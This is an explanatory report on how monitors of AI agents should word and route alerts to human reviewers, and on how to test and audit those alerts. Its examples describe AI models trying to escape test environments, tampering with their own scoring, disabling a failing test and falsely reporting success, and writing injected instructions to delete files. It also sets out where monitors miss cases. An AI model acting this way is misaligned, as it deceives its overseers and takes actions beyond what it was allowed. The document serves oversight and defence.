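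Pressure to act is a good explanation for Kenwood, since people could die during a delay if a gun is real. It explains the arrests poorly, because Detroit police did nothing about the watches for five months, then took more than four months to arrest Williams once they had a warrant. The file on Dillon had no new entries for six months before the officer applied for a warrant. The officers may still have felt pressure to close a case, and Garvie lists wanting to make an arrest among the biases that affect people who review possible matches.

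The lack of rules about what a lead permits best explains the two arrests. The Michigan report called for "further investigation", and the detective could claim that the lineup counted, although it added almost no evidence. Jacksonville Beach's written policy called results "strictly investigative leads", but Dillon's lawyers allege that it didn't specify what other evidence an officer needed, what to tell a judge or who should review the application. New York's police guide also states that a possible match isn't enough for an arrest, yet Garvie describes New York detectives who texted a possible match to a witness and asked whether this was the man who often came into the store. Detroit and Indiana now have a more specific rule that forbids arrests based only on a facial recognition result and a photo lineup.

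Kenwood is different because there was a rule that the safety office should decide whether to call the police. But the principal could report the alert without the office's approval, and the school's officer could call the precinct without checking whether the alert was still active. Griffith (2026), in *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*, reports that the students nevertheless allege the schools had "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts".

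We know of these cases only because something went badly wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often qualifiers get lost. Dillon's lawyers count 15 publicly known wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors in the United States. Police ran about 8,000 searches a month on Florida's system alone in 2016, and nobody knows how many wrongful arrests never became public.

### Who may act, and what must stay on the alert

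A company should decide in advance what each person may do with a flag, based on its evidence status. For a suspected leak by an AI agent, the rules might be:

| Status | Who may act | What they may do |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor only | Reviewer on duty | Open the session and, if the tier justifies it, pause the agent |
| Reviewer has confirmed the leak from the log | Incident team | Remove the agent's access and tell the customer |
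| Canceled | Reviewer on duty | Restart the agent and tell everyone who received the flag |

People can take easily reversed steps before an alert is checked, but should wait for the check before doing anything hard to undo. In a school, a principal could lock the doors because of an unreviewed alert, but only the safety office could call the police based on that alert. Anyone who sees a gun themselves should still call the police, because cameras also miss guns. A student injured in a 2025 shooting at a Nashville school alleges that Omnilert's software failed to detect the attacker's handgun.

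People who need to know about an alert but aren't supposed to act on it can usually wait for the result of the review. At Kenwood the review would have taken two minutes, and the principal would have learned about the alert and its cancellation together. If the principal needs to know immediately to lock the doors, the notice should begin with "Under review. The safety office will call the police if it confirms a gun."

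Cancellations need at least as much care as alerts. The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts and that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees the same format. The students' lawyers at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law say on their page *Omnilert* that the students want a court to bar the county from using the software until the county has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff.

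The safest way to pass on an alert is to send a link to a single record that shows its current status. When a reviewer cancels the alert, everyone who opens the link sees the change, including people the reviewer doesn't know. The status should stay visible when someone enlarges a picture or plays a video. The system should also ask each recipient to confirm they have seen the cancellation, and someone should phone those who don't, which at Kenwood would have had to happen within 11 minutes.

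People will still take screenshots and write summaries, so the qualifiers have to be short enough to copy. A forwarded flag needs its source, its measured precision, what had been checked and as of when, and a person to ask. It could read, "This flag came from the monitor, and about 1 in 20 flags like it are real. As of 7:04 p.m., no one had read the session. Check with the reviewer on duty before acting." A raw score, like the 93% in Dillon's case, can't replace the measured precision.

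When someone adds a confirmation, they should also record what they looked at. A second reviewer who reads only the monitor's summary may repeat the monitor's mistake, as the manager did in Dillon's lineup. A manager who then hears that "two checks agree" will be too confident. The second reviewer should read the log before seeing the first verdict. A note such as "Second reviewer read the full log and found the file transfer" shows the manager that the second check used its own evidence.

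## Write the alert for people who oversee AI systems

People can pass on a qualifier only if the alert included it. Most public information about alerts for AI agents comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, the only companies GovAI knew to have published anything about how they monitor agents' sessions afterward.

### How monitors report to people in 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor for the coding agents used inside the company. The monitor, which then ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads the agents' sessions, including their written reasoning, and gives each suspicious session a category and a severity. OpenAI sends the more severe cases to a person within 30 minutes. Over tens of millions of sessions, the monitor raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level.

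"Moderate" describes how bad the behavior would be, but a manager could easily read it as "moderately likely". A category and a severity also don't show whether anyone has checked the session.

Some of Anthropic's alerts reach people after software has responded. In July 2026 the company disclosed that Claude models had gained access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that the company built afterward to watch its own tests as they run. If a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. That person then needs to find out what the model did before the block and whether the test can safely run again. An alert that reads only "escape attempt" could send them looking for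 a process that has already ended, so the alert should list what the classifier has done.

### What an empty top tier means

OpenAI's top tier may be empty because its agents did nothing terrible, but it would also be empty if the monitor missed the worst cases or gave them a lower grade.

How much the silence proves depends on *h*, the share of real cases that would have received a top-level alert. If *n* real cases occurred and the monitor's chance of catching each one was independent of the others, the chance of no alert at all is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. The table gives the largest number of real cases for which that chance is still at least 5%:

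| Share of real cases that get a top-level alert | Real cases that could have gone unnoticed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 |
| 60% | 3 |
| 36% | 6 |
| 5% | 58 |

The number of sessions affects the rate but not these figures. If the monitor read 30 million sessions, 58 cases would be about one in 500,000. So the empty tier is good evidence that the worst behavior is rare, even with a weak monitor, but without a good estimate of *h* it can't show that there was none. The real number could also be higher than in the table if the cases resemble each other, because a monitor that misses one will probably miss the rest.

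Companies estimate *h* with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts they write to include harmful actions an agent might take. GovAI found that the published results don't establish its value. Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag these transcripts but not how many reach human review, and later filters can discard a flagged transcript before a person sees it. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged everything employees had flagged independently, but this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious cases.

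The missing figures could make a large difference. Suppose a monitor flags 90 of 100 synthetic attacks, later filters keep half of those, and reviewers recognize 80% of the attacks that reach them. A person would raise the alarm for only 36 of the 100. If the company announced that it had found no serious incidents, a reader who knew only the 90% figure would think that probably at most one had slipped through, when the correct estimate is at most six.

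GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of agents' output that they monitor, the share of synthetic attacks that reach a reviewer, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the delay before detection. The synthetic attacks have to resemble real ones, or the percentages mean little. An executive could ask for the same figures inside the company.

A search can also find nothing because it didn't cover everything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first search of about 141,000 transcripts, which found three incidents. That search had left out a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. In August, while collecting material for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found those transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. It then widened the search to the 481 million transcripts mentioned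 earlier and found nothing else as serious.

In another case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting meant for internal use turned off both the blocking and the logging of flagged conversations on platforms where contractors rated Claude's answers. This lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and affected the access of about 50,000 people. Anyone who counted the recorded flags from those platforms would have found none, whatever the contractors had done.

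OpenAI's monitor missed less than 0.1% of coding traffic, mostly from custom or local setups. That could still be up to 30,000 out of 30 million sessions, and an unusual setup may be riskier than an average one. A more informative statement about an empty tier would therefore be "The monitor read 30 million sessions, over 99.9% of the total, and put none in the top tier. In tests, 60 of 100 staged cases reached that tier."

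When the first alert arrives in an empty tier, nobody has measured the tier's precision, and nobody on duty has handled such an alert. Zero alerts in 30 million sessions suggests that false alerts are rare, but real cases may be just as rare, so the first alert could easily be real or false. It should carry the note "First alert at this level, so no record yet" instead of a percentage. Reviewers can get some practice with seeded test flags.

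### When reviewers dismiss correct flags

A flag can fail even after it reaches a person. AI companies train models partly in environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. Some environments have faults that let a model score well by cheating. Anthropic uses monitors to flag these environments, and people decide what to do about them. By spring 2026 the company was making environments faster than it could check them, so in April it froze all changes for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and returned them to use only after someone had fixed them.

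Anthropic also found that reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. Anthropic doesn't say how many correct flags were dismissed or why. A growing queue probably encouraged quick decisions, and people who have closed many false flags may expect the next one to be false too.

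Such a mistake can do harm that the reviewer has no way to notice. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments to find out what effect they have. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own scoring. Anthropic's public models didn't misbehave to the same degree in the same simulations. A single flawed environment among many sound ones would presumably do much less harm.

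Many systems let a reviewer close a flag by clicking "false positive". That can mean the behavior never happened, it happened but somebody had allowed it, or the reviewer didn't find it in the time available. Only the first two are reasons to dismiss a flag. A dismissal form could ask which of the two applies and where the evidence is. A reviewer might answer, "Allowed: the user asked for this at 1:50 p.m." A reviewer who can't answer should mark the flag as unresolved.

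A second reviewer can check dismissals, but not all of them are worth checking. Suppose reviewers in the running example wrongly dismiss one in ten real problems and correctly dismiss every false flag:

| | Tier A | Tier B |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissals | 46 | About 478 |
| Real problems among them | 6 (13%) | 2 or 3 (0.5%) |
| Cost of a second check of each one | $920 | About $9,550 |
| Losses prevented | $12,000 | $5,000 |

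At the costs used earlier, the company should check every tier A dismissal and a random sample of those in tier B. The calculation assumes the second reviewer catches every mistake, so the real benefit would be smaller, but for tier A the calculated benefit is well above the cost.

Stricter rules also slow down the many dismissals that are correct. Anthropic expects to work more closely with environment owners to make its flags more precise, which would reduce the number of dismissals. An environment's owner knows it best but also has a reason to want it back in training, so it would be safer for someone else to approve the dismissal.

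### Two reviewers, one grade, different reasons

People who agree on a grade can disagree about why it is right. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic's previous rating was "very low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

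In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed with "low" as a best guess of the risk, mainly because they thought the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

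Anthropic's argument relies partly on limited capability too, since its first claim is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. But Anthropic also claims that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that the company would probably limit the harm from most other kinds of misalignment.

The difference matters when something changes. If Anthropic trained a much more capable model, the METR researchers' main reason for "low" would immediately weaken, while someone who trusted the training and safeguards might see no reason to change the grade. If the monitoring broke down for a month, the person who trusted the safeguards should worry more than the researchers. An executive who knows only that both parties chose "low" can't tell which changes should prompt a new assessment.

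The executive may also mistake the two grades for independent findings. Jurkovic and colleagues made their own judgment, but they based their review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so Anthropic had selected their evidence. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions, and METR states that the feedback process changed none of its conclusions.

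The same thing can happen inside a single report. Anthropic rates unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment as "very unlikely" based on four arguments. According to its headings, two of these suggest that such misalignment is "unlikely" and two that it is "somewhat unlikely". Four moderate arguments can together make a strong one if they are independent. But the argument from experience with earlier models assumes that Anthropic would have noticed severe misalignment in them, which is close to the first claim about covert capabilities. If that claim is wrong, several of the other arguments become weaker.

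METR has also agreed with Anthropic's grade for the risk from AI that automates research while disputing Anthropic's support for it. In May, METR (2026) agreed that this risk was very low but found that the evidence in Anthropic's February report didn't establish it. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A reader who saw only "METR agrees: low" would have missed the possible threshold crossing.

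A grade and its main qualification can fit in one heading. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) used a ten-word heading to report that METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low. An alert can also briefly state its tier, the main reason for it and what would change it.

### Build the alert field by field

Suppose a monitor in the running example sends the alert "Suspected sabotage, high". "High" could refer to the probability or the harm, and "suspected" doesn't show whether anyone has read the log. "Sabotage" is an accusation about intent, and the alert doesn't describe what the agent did.

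If the session is in tier A, where 60% of flags are real, a better version might be:

| Field | Text of the alert |
|---|---|
| What the agent did | At 2:12 p.m. it turned off a failing test of the payment code. At 2:15 p.m. it reported that all tests had passed. |
| What this may mean | It may have hidden a fault on purpose, or it may have thought the test was broken. |
| Tier and recent record | Level 3 of 3 (highest). Reviewers found a real problem in 60 of the last 100 flags at this level (April 1–30). |
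| Severity | Serious. If the code has a fault, it could charge customers twice. |
| Who has checked | No one has read this session yet. Software paused the agent at 2:16 p.m. |
| Next step and deadline | Reviewer on duty: read the log from 2:05 p.m. and decide by 4 p.m., when the code goes live. |
| Would raise concern | The agent wrote that the test had found a real fault. |
| Would lower concern | A user had told the agent to skip the test. |

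The first two fields separate what the log contains from what somebody concludes from it. In an example from OpenAI's March report, an agent that had received hundreds of automated prompts asking for the time began to write instructions telling its "user" to delete important files. This looked like prompt injection, which means planting instructions in a text so that an AI model reading it will obey them. OpenAI thought the agent was extremely confused, while some readers of the transcript thought it was trying to make the prompts stop. Both sides agreed about what the agent had written, so an alert that quoted it would have been useful to both. An alert labeled "attempted attack on user" would have given people a conclusion about the agent's intent before they had read the transcript.

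The record needs a definition of "real problem". If reviewers count every test that an agent turned off without permission, 60% is the chance that a tier A flag points to such a test, and the chance of sabotage could be far lower. If one in ten of those problems was deliberate, only 6% of tier A flags would involve sabotage. Putting "60%" beside the word "sabotage" would then exaggerate the chance tenfold. A company that wants to report the chance of sabotage has to count those cases separately, and with only six such cases in every 100 tier A flags, its estimate would be rough for a long time.

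The dates show whether the record is still current. A reviewer who saw "60 of the last 100" with last year's dates would know to ask for a new count. Even with a current count of 60 real problems in 100 flags, the true rate is probably between 50% and 69%, so changing the label every time the count moves by two or three would only distract people.

An alert should give the severity on its own line and describe the harm in plain words. A reviewer can check "could charge customers twice" against the code, but would need a manual to interpret a severity of "4".

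The deadline should be the time when the harm becomes permanent, which here is 4 p.m., when the code goes live. This agent has already stopped, so a reviewer with several urgent flags can safely leave it for an hour. A fixed 30-minute limit for review is simpler to enforce and suits an agent that is still running. The monitor often can't determine when the harm becomes permanent, and the alert then needs a default deadline, marked as a default.

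A 40-minute log may contain thousands of lines, and the last two fields give the reviewer two things to look for. They also let the next person update the alert without starting again. But a reviewer may look for those two things and nothing else. Someone checking for a skipped test could scroll past the line where the agent copied a password. It may be better to show these fields only after the reviewer has read the main part of the log, at least for serious flags. A monitor that writes the fields itself could also invent plausible evidence to look for, so the designer should start with a fixed list for each kind of problem.

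### Who can call a flag "confirmed"?

In the mpox definitions, a case was "confirmed" only after a laboratory had found the virus itself. An AI company could similarly require someone to check the original log, without relying on the monitor's account, before anyone calls a flag "confirmed". A higher score or a second run of the same monitor wouldn't count as a check.

The main reason for the rule is that people stop checking once they read "confirmed". A manager can also repeat the word without any of the details, and if it sometimes means only that the monitor reported high confidence, the people who hear it secondhand can't tell. In Anthropic's experience, reviewers sometimes wrongly dismiss flags. They will sometimes wrongly accept them too, which is another reason for care.

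A second reviewer can help if the two make different mistakes. The reviewer in the section on trust accepted 90% of real tier A flags and 20% of false ones. If "confirmed" requires one such check, 54 real flags and eight false ones get the label, so it is right 87% of the time. If it requires two independent checks, about 49 real flags and two false ones get the label, so it is right about 97% of the time. But if the second reviewer repeats the first one's mistakes, the label is still right only 87% of the time, even though it sounds more reliable.

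The stricter rule also leaves more real problems without the "confirmed" label. Of the 60 real problems in tier A, six remain unconfirmed with one check and about 11 with two independent checks. The rule is meant to prevent false accusations, but it will hide real problems if staff treat "unconfirmed" as "probably nothing". It will also slow the response if people think they need a confirmed flag before they can act.

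Requiring a second reviewer also has practical problems. A small company may have only one person who understands the agent's code, and two reviewers with the same training and habits aren't very independent. Some claims hardly need a second opinion. If the log contains the command that turned off the test, for example, two people will read it the same way.

One reviewer who has read the log is enough to confirm an act that the log shows directly. A second reviewer should read the log, without knowing the first verdict, before the alert calls a claim about intent confirmed or the company takes a step it can't easily undo. After only the first review, the alert could read "Confirmed by one reviewer: the agent turned off the test. Not confirmed: that it meant to hide a fault." The company shouldn't wait for either review to take a reversible step, such as pausing the agent.

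The alert should also show when the two reviewers disagree. In the example, about five real problems in tier A would pass the first check and fail the second. Marking them "not confirmed" would make them look like flags nobody had opened, even though a careful reviewer believes each one is real.

### Versions for a reviewer, an executive and the public

The full alert suits reviewers because they have to investigate. Executives usually don't, so it makes more sense to write to them after the first check, or earlier if only they can make an urgent decision. If every tier A flag went to an executive immediately, 40 of the 100 would be false alarms, and a reviewer could deal with the other 60 sooner. The public generally needs to hear about an incident once the company knows who was affected, or sooner if people have to protect themselves.

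Suppose the reviewer finds that the agent did turn off the test, and that the code never went live. The later versions might read:

| Reader | Message |
|---|---|
| Executive | A coding agent turned off a payment test without permission and reported that all tests had passed. One reviewer has confirmed this from the log. The agent is paused and the code didn't go live. We don't yet know if it acted deliberately. A second reviewer will report by noon tomorrow. You don't need to do anything before then. |
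| Public | On May 4, one of our AI agents turned off a test of our payment software and wrongly reported that all tests had passed. We stopped the change before it reached customers. Two reviewers read the full log and couldn't determine whether the agent acted deliberately. We searched all 100,000 agent sessions from that month and found two similar cases. |

Neither message mentions tier A. The tier showed the reviewer how likely the flag was to be real, and the 60% no longer applies once someone has confirmed the act from the log. Keeping "high-confidence alert" in the executive's version would only add an outdated estimate to a confirmed finding. If the executive has to decide before anyone reads the log, the message does need to say how often alerts in that tier are real, for example, "About 6 in 10 alerts like this one are real, and no one has checked this one."

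The public version should describe the search as well as its result. A count of three incidents limited to "the sessions we have searched so far" would have stayed true when Anthropic found a fourth, unlike "there were three incidents". The phrase "no evidence" also needs a description of the search, because readers may think a thorough search found nothing when the log may not record what the agent intended.

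Executives and the public also see totals, which can mislead more than any single alert. "The monitor raised 5,600 flags last month" sounds like a disaster, and "we found no top-level cases" like a clean record. In the running example, a better summary would be "Reviewers opened the 600 highest-scoring flags and found 85 real problems. A sample of the other 5,000 suggests they contain about ten more." The estimate of ten requires a large sample. If the company sampled 300 flags and found no real problems, it could say only that the 5,000 probably contained fewer than 50.

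### Is the extra detail worth reading?

The full alert has about 150 words, compared with three in "Suspected sabotage, high". If it takes 40 seconds to read, a reviewer who opens every flag in tiers A and B spends nearly seven hours reading alerts, on top of 100 hours reviewing sessions. The alert would make up for its reading time if it shortened the average ten-minute review by 40 seconds, which seems likely if it gives the right place in the log.

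A one-line description is enough for tier C alerts, because reviewers open only a sample of them. Reading 5,000 full-length alerts would take about 56 hours and turn up at most ten real problems.

An alert with eight well-written fields takes time to read, but the greater danger may be that the investigation seems complete, and the reviewer may approve the monitor's conclusion without opening the log. In the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, people who saw a score for each step of an AI's argument checked other sources less. To make it harder to close a flag without opening the log, the form could ask for one fact that is in the log but not in the alert, such as the command the agent used. That would add a few seconds to the review.

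The alert's description of what the agent did usually comes from a language model, which can make mistakes, so each statement needs a link to the log line that supports it. If reviewers find that a field is often wrong or empty, the company should remove it.

### What has direct support from overseers

None of the experiments described so far tested alert wording on people whose job is to review AI agents. The advice in this section therefore comes mostly from other readers, and some of it comes from argument alone:

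| Advice | Where the support comes from |
|---|---|
| Describe exactly what the agent did | An experiment in which 210 people judged an AI model's choices in a puzzle |
| Give the tier's measured record | Experiments with students at simulated control panels, who knew each tier's precision |
| Put a number beside the word | Experiments with people reading climate and intelligence reports |
| Show the tier's rank, as in "3 of 3" | A survey experiment on storm forecasts |
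| Attach a next step | Practice in hospitals, without random assignment |
| Show who has checked | An official inquiry and lawsuits about false alerts |
| Require a reason for each dismissal | Anthropic's account of mistakes by its own reviewers |
| Reserve "confirmed" for an independent check | Case definitions in medicine, and the arithmetic above |
| List what would raise or lower concern | Argument only |

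The puzzle experiment is the closest to a reviewer's work because people had to accept or reject an AI model's output. A precise description helped them reject wrong answers, but they saw short recorded turns rather than long logs, and they had no queue. Unlike the experiments, Anthropic's account comes from people who oversee AI systems. It shows that reviewers dismiss correct flags, but without a comparison group it can't show whether a stricter form would stop them.

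## Test what readers understand, and audit the tiers in use

The alerts in the previous section are drafts until people who didn't write them have read them. Before release, a company can test whether readers understand its labels. Whether the labels stay accurate depends on what the agents do later, so the company also has to audit the tiers in use.

### Ask questions with right and wrong answers

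Asking reviewers "Is this label clear?" doesn't test whether they understand it, because someone who has confidently misread the label will say yes. The State Department official in 1951 would probably have called "serious possibility" clear until Kent told him what odds it stood for.

Suppose a company wants to test this tier B label: "Small chance of a data leak. About 1 in 20 flags like this one is real. No one has read this session yet." Four questions cover what a reviewer needs to get from it:

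| Question | Right answer | Dangerous answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which of our three tiers is most likely to be real, and which is least? | A most, C least | C most |
| If you open 40 flags with this label, how many will be real problems? | About 2 | None |
| What has been checked so far, and by whom? | Only the monitor has read the session | A person has confirmed the leak |
| What would you do next? | Open the session | Close the flag unread, or tell the customer about a leak |

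The ranking question should show the tiers' names without level numbers, since "level 2 of 3" reveals the answer. Three names have six possible orders, so someone who guesses has a one-in-six chance of being right. The second question asks about 40 flags so that people have to use the number, not just copy it. The US Food and Drug Administration recommends similar questions for testing nonprescription drug labels. Its *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) gives the example of asking how many teaspoons a mother should give an eight-year-old who weighs 52 pounds.

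People should answer the last two questions in their own words, because a list of options gives them clues. FDA points out that someone choosing between "okay" and "not okay" will be right half the time by chance. According to ANSI's *Criteria for Safety Symbols* (2011), the 1998 edition of the US standard for safety symbols, which the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) approves, discouraged multiple choice. According to CPSC's *Meeting of the ANSI Committee Z535 on Safety Signs and Colors* (2021), the standard's committee voted in 2021 to drop it, and the 2022 edition did so. Multiple choice is still worth using for AI flags if a reviewer's screen offers only three buttons, because a question with the same three buttons is more realistic, as long as the tester then asks why the person chose that one.

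Open answers are harder to score, so the designer should write down the acceptable ones before the test. *Symbol Comprehension Testing Protocol* (1991), which covers safety symbols, shows how strict to be. For a picture of a hand near gears, it rejects "gears and hand" as the meaning and "be careful" as the action. An acceptable answer mentions the danger from moving gears and the need to keep one's hands away. For a flag, "look into it" should likewise fail, because it doesn't show whether the person would read the log or just ask a colleague.

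Response time is also worth recording, because a reviewer who misreads a label quickly probably won't look it up. *Evaluation of pharmaceutical pictogram comprehension among adults in the Philippines* singles out wrong answers that people gave within five seconds, a quarter of the time allowed.

### Existing pass marks

The draft ANSI standard quoted in the 1991 protocol requires at least 85% of people to interpret a symbol correctly. It allows no more than 5% to make a "critical confusion", a mistake that could cause harm, such as taking the symbol to mean the opposite. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) reports that the 85% mark is still in use, while the international standard requires 67%.

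The limit on dangerous mistakes suits AI flags because, if 15 of 100 people misread the tier B label, it matters whether they expect four real problems in 40 flags or would close the flag unread. Experts can't reliably predict which labels will pass. ANSI's committee found that some symbols in its own 1991 standard had not reached 85%, and it replaced them, removed them or moved them to an annex.

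In Europe, drug companies have to consult patients about the leaflet that comes with a medicine. The European Commission's *Guideline on the Readability of the Labelling and Package Leaflet* (2009) describes one way to do this. An interviewer meets people one at a time for up to 45 minutes and asks 12 to 15 questions, worded and ordered differently from the leaflet. The company revises the leaflet until it works for a group of ten, then tests it on ten new people. For every question, 90% of participants should find the information and 90% of those should understand it, which the guideline translates into 16 of 20 people doing both.

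The company must not average results across questions. In the test of the tier B label, all 20 people might answer the first three questions correctly, while only eight choose the right action in the fourth. The average would be 85%, even though most of them would do the wrong thing.

FDA also considers how much a result could owe to chance. The company sets a target before the study and passes only if the whole 95% interval for the true rate is above it. The rules therefore disagree about a label that 85 of 100 people understand:

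| Rule | Does 85 out of 100 pass? |
|---|---|
| International standard: 67% correct | Yes |
| ANSI: 85% correct, at most 5% critical confusions | Yes, if no more than five of the wrong answers are dangerous |
| European Commission: 16 of 20 on every question | An equal rate (17 of 20) passes, if every question does as well |
| FDA: whole 95% interval above the target | Not if the target is 85% |

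With 85 correct answers out of 100, the interval runs from about 77% to 91%, so the true rate could easily be below 85%. To pass FDA's rule with a target of 85%, about 93 of the 100 people would have to answer correctly. With 16 correct out of 20, the interval is much wider, from 58% to 92%. If only 65% of readers understand a label, there is still about a 12% chance that at least 16 of 20 will answer a given question correctly.

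A test of 20 people is still the sensible choice for most companies, because it finds the worst misunderstandings cheaply and leaves time to fix them. At the earlier rate of $20 for ten minutes, 20 sessions of 45 minutes cost $1,800 in reviewers' time, which is less than one missed problem costs. Outside studies cost more. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Warning Label Safety Symbol Research Summary* budgets $54,540 to test ten symbols on 80 people, half of whom also join a focus group. A company with only 12 reviewers can test all of them, and the result needs a confidence interval only if the company applies it to people it hires later.

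The participants and setting also affect the score. The European guideline excludes doctors, nurses and pharmacists, and a company should exclude the people who built the monitor. It should include some managers and lawyers, who may receive a forwarded flag without any training. Participants should see the label on a realistic screen. Lesch and McDevitt (2002), in *Methodological Issues in Testing Comprehension of Safety Symbols*, note that measured comprehension depends on the symbol, the test method, the scoring and the context. An 85% score is therefore hard to compare across different companies' tests.

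Passing the test doesn't guarantee good decisions. The FDA warns that comprehension studies don't predict what people will do with a drug. Similarly, a reviewer who answers all four questions correctly may still close flags unread at the end of a long shift.

### Count how many flags prove real

After release, the company needs to measure each tier's precision. Suppose an auditor picks 50 tier A flags at random, reads the logs and finds 30 real problems. The best estimate of the tier's precision is 60%, with a 95% interval of roughly 46% to 72%, so "about 6 in 10" is a fair description.

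The audited flags have to be a random sample, because reviewers who choose their own will pick the suspicious ones and make the tier look better than it is. The auditor should also not see the tier or the first reviewer's verdict, since either could sway a close decision. Anthropic's reviewers dismissed some correct flags, and an audit that copied such verdicts would understate precision.

Some flags will remain unresolved. If the auditor finds 27 real problems and 18 false alarms and can't decide about five flags, the share of real problems in the sample is between 54% and 64%. Leaving out the five would give exactly 60%, with no sign that some flags were undecided.

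If the next month's sample has 27 real problems in 50, the label can stay, because chance could easily explain the difference. After the tenfold drop in the running example, the auditor would find about six real problems in 46. That gives an interval of 6% to 26%, so the company should change the label at once. It should also announce the change, because a reviewer who has seen the same label hundreds of times may not notice a new number in it.

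The company could instead raise the threshold until tier A is right 60% of the time again. This keeps the label accurate but moves some real problems into tier B, where reviewers get to them later. Changing the number is usually better, unless tier A triggers an automatic response that is only worthwhile at high precision, such as pausing the agent. The company needs to repeat the comprehension test if it changes a tier's name, but not if it only changes the number. The FDA and the European Commission both expect new testing after a substantial change to a label or leaflet.

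### Sample the low tiers and the unflagged sessions

An audit of tier A alone can miss a serious failure. Suppose a new version of the agent writes less about its reasoning, and the monitor scores half of the sessions that belong in tier A too low for that tier. Tier A now has 50 flags, 30 of them real. Its precision is still 60%, so the label is still accurate and the audit finds nothing wrong, even though half of the tier's real problems have moved to tier B. Tier B's precision has risen from 5% to 10%, but only an audit of that tier would reveal the change.

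Real problems can also go from tier C to unflagged, and nobody would normally read those sessions. The company has to read some of them, but a small sample can't measure how often rare problems are missed. As with the earlier sample of tier C flags, finding no problems in 300 random unflagged sessions would show only that probably fewer than 1% contain one. There could still be more than 900 problems among the 94,400 unflagged sessions, although the true number in the example is five. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 would require reading about 3,000 sessions, at a cost of $60,000.

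The smaller sample is worth its $6,000 because it can reveal a common problem that the monitor doesn't recognize. If agents began to fake test results in 2% of unflagged sessions, a sample of 300 would have a 99.8% chance of including at least one case. The company can also read extra sessions that scored just below the lowest threshold, where misses are most likely. It should report those separately, because including them would make the overall rate look too high.

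### Seeded test flags

Precision doesn't show whether reviewers recognize the real problems they open. A team can test this by putting flags with known answers into the reviewers' queue. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) recommends inserting invented failures, outputs known to be bad and replays of near misses, then measuring how many the overseers catch. For cases from the company's own history, it suggests working out the right answer with plenty of time and comparing it with what people catch under their normal workload. If reviewers catch 18 of 20 old cases when they have plenty of time and 12 in the normal queue, the workload probably accounts for much of the difference.

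Airports have long tested their screeners this way. Software inserts stored images of prohibited items into X-ray images of real bags, records whether the screener notices, and then reveals the test. This also gives screeners practice with items they almost never see, which matters because people are more likely to miss rare things.

Seeded flags test only the reviewers, because they enter the queue after the monitor has run. To test both, the company has to plant a staged transcript among the sessions the monitor checks. If five reviewers get four seeded flags each and catch 16 of the 20, the team's true catch rate could be anywhere from 58% to 92%, and four flags each are far too few to rank individual reviewers.

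Twenty seeded flags take more than three hours of review time that could have gone to real flags. If all 20 are in tier B, they raise the share of apparently real problems there from 5% to nearly 9%, so reviewers may start to expect too many real problems in that tier. The company should leave seeded flags out of the published precision and tell reviewers which flags were tests once they have decided.

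The loss of trust could be worse. A reviewer who has spent an evening on a fake data leak may resent it and assume that the next alarming flag is also a test. Telling reviewers in advance that some flags are tests is fairer, but it also makes it easier for them to dismiss a real flag as a test. It is safest for reviewers to treat every flag as real and for the software to reveal a test as soon as they submit a decision, before anyone pauses an agent or calls a customer. Someone on duty also needs a list of the current tests, in case a reviewer phones for help before submitting a decision.

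### Signs that a scheme is failing

The records from these checks, together with ordinary logs of what reviewers do, can show that a scheme is going wrong before a serious incident does:

| Sign | Possible cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers treat two tiers alike | The names sound alike, or the tiers have the same next step | Whether the two tiers differ in precision |
| Nearly everything is in the middle tier | The thresholds are too far apart, or people use the tier to avoid deciding | Precision at the top and bottom of the tier |
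| The top tier is never used | The worst cases are rare, or the monitor grades them too low | How many staged cases reach the tier |
| Reviewers dismiss flags without giving reasons | The queue is too long, or the form doesn't require a reason | A random sample of those dismissals |

Reviewers are sometimes right to treat two tiers alike. At the costs given earlier, for example, they should open every flag in both tier A and tier B. The company should therefore compare reviewers' behavior with the instructions for each tier. If the instructions differ but the behavior doesn't, the tier names may be the reason. Wogalter and colleagues report that people consistently see "danger" as the most serious of four standard warning words and "notice" as the least, but distinguish less clearly between "warning" and "caution". If two tiers have the same precision and the same next step, the company can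 merge them.

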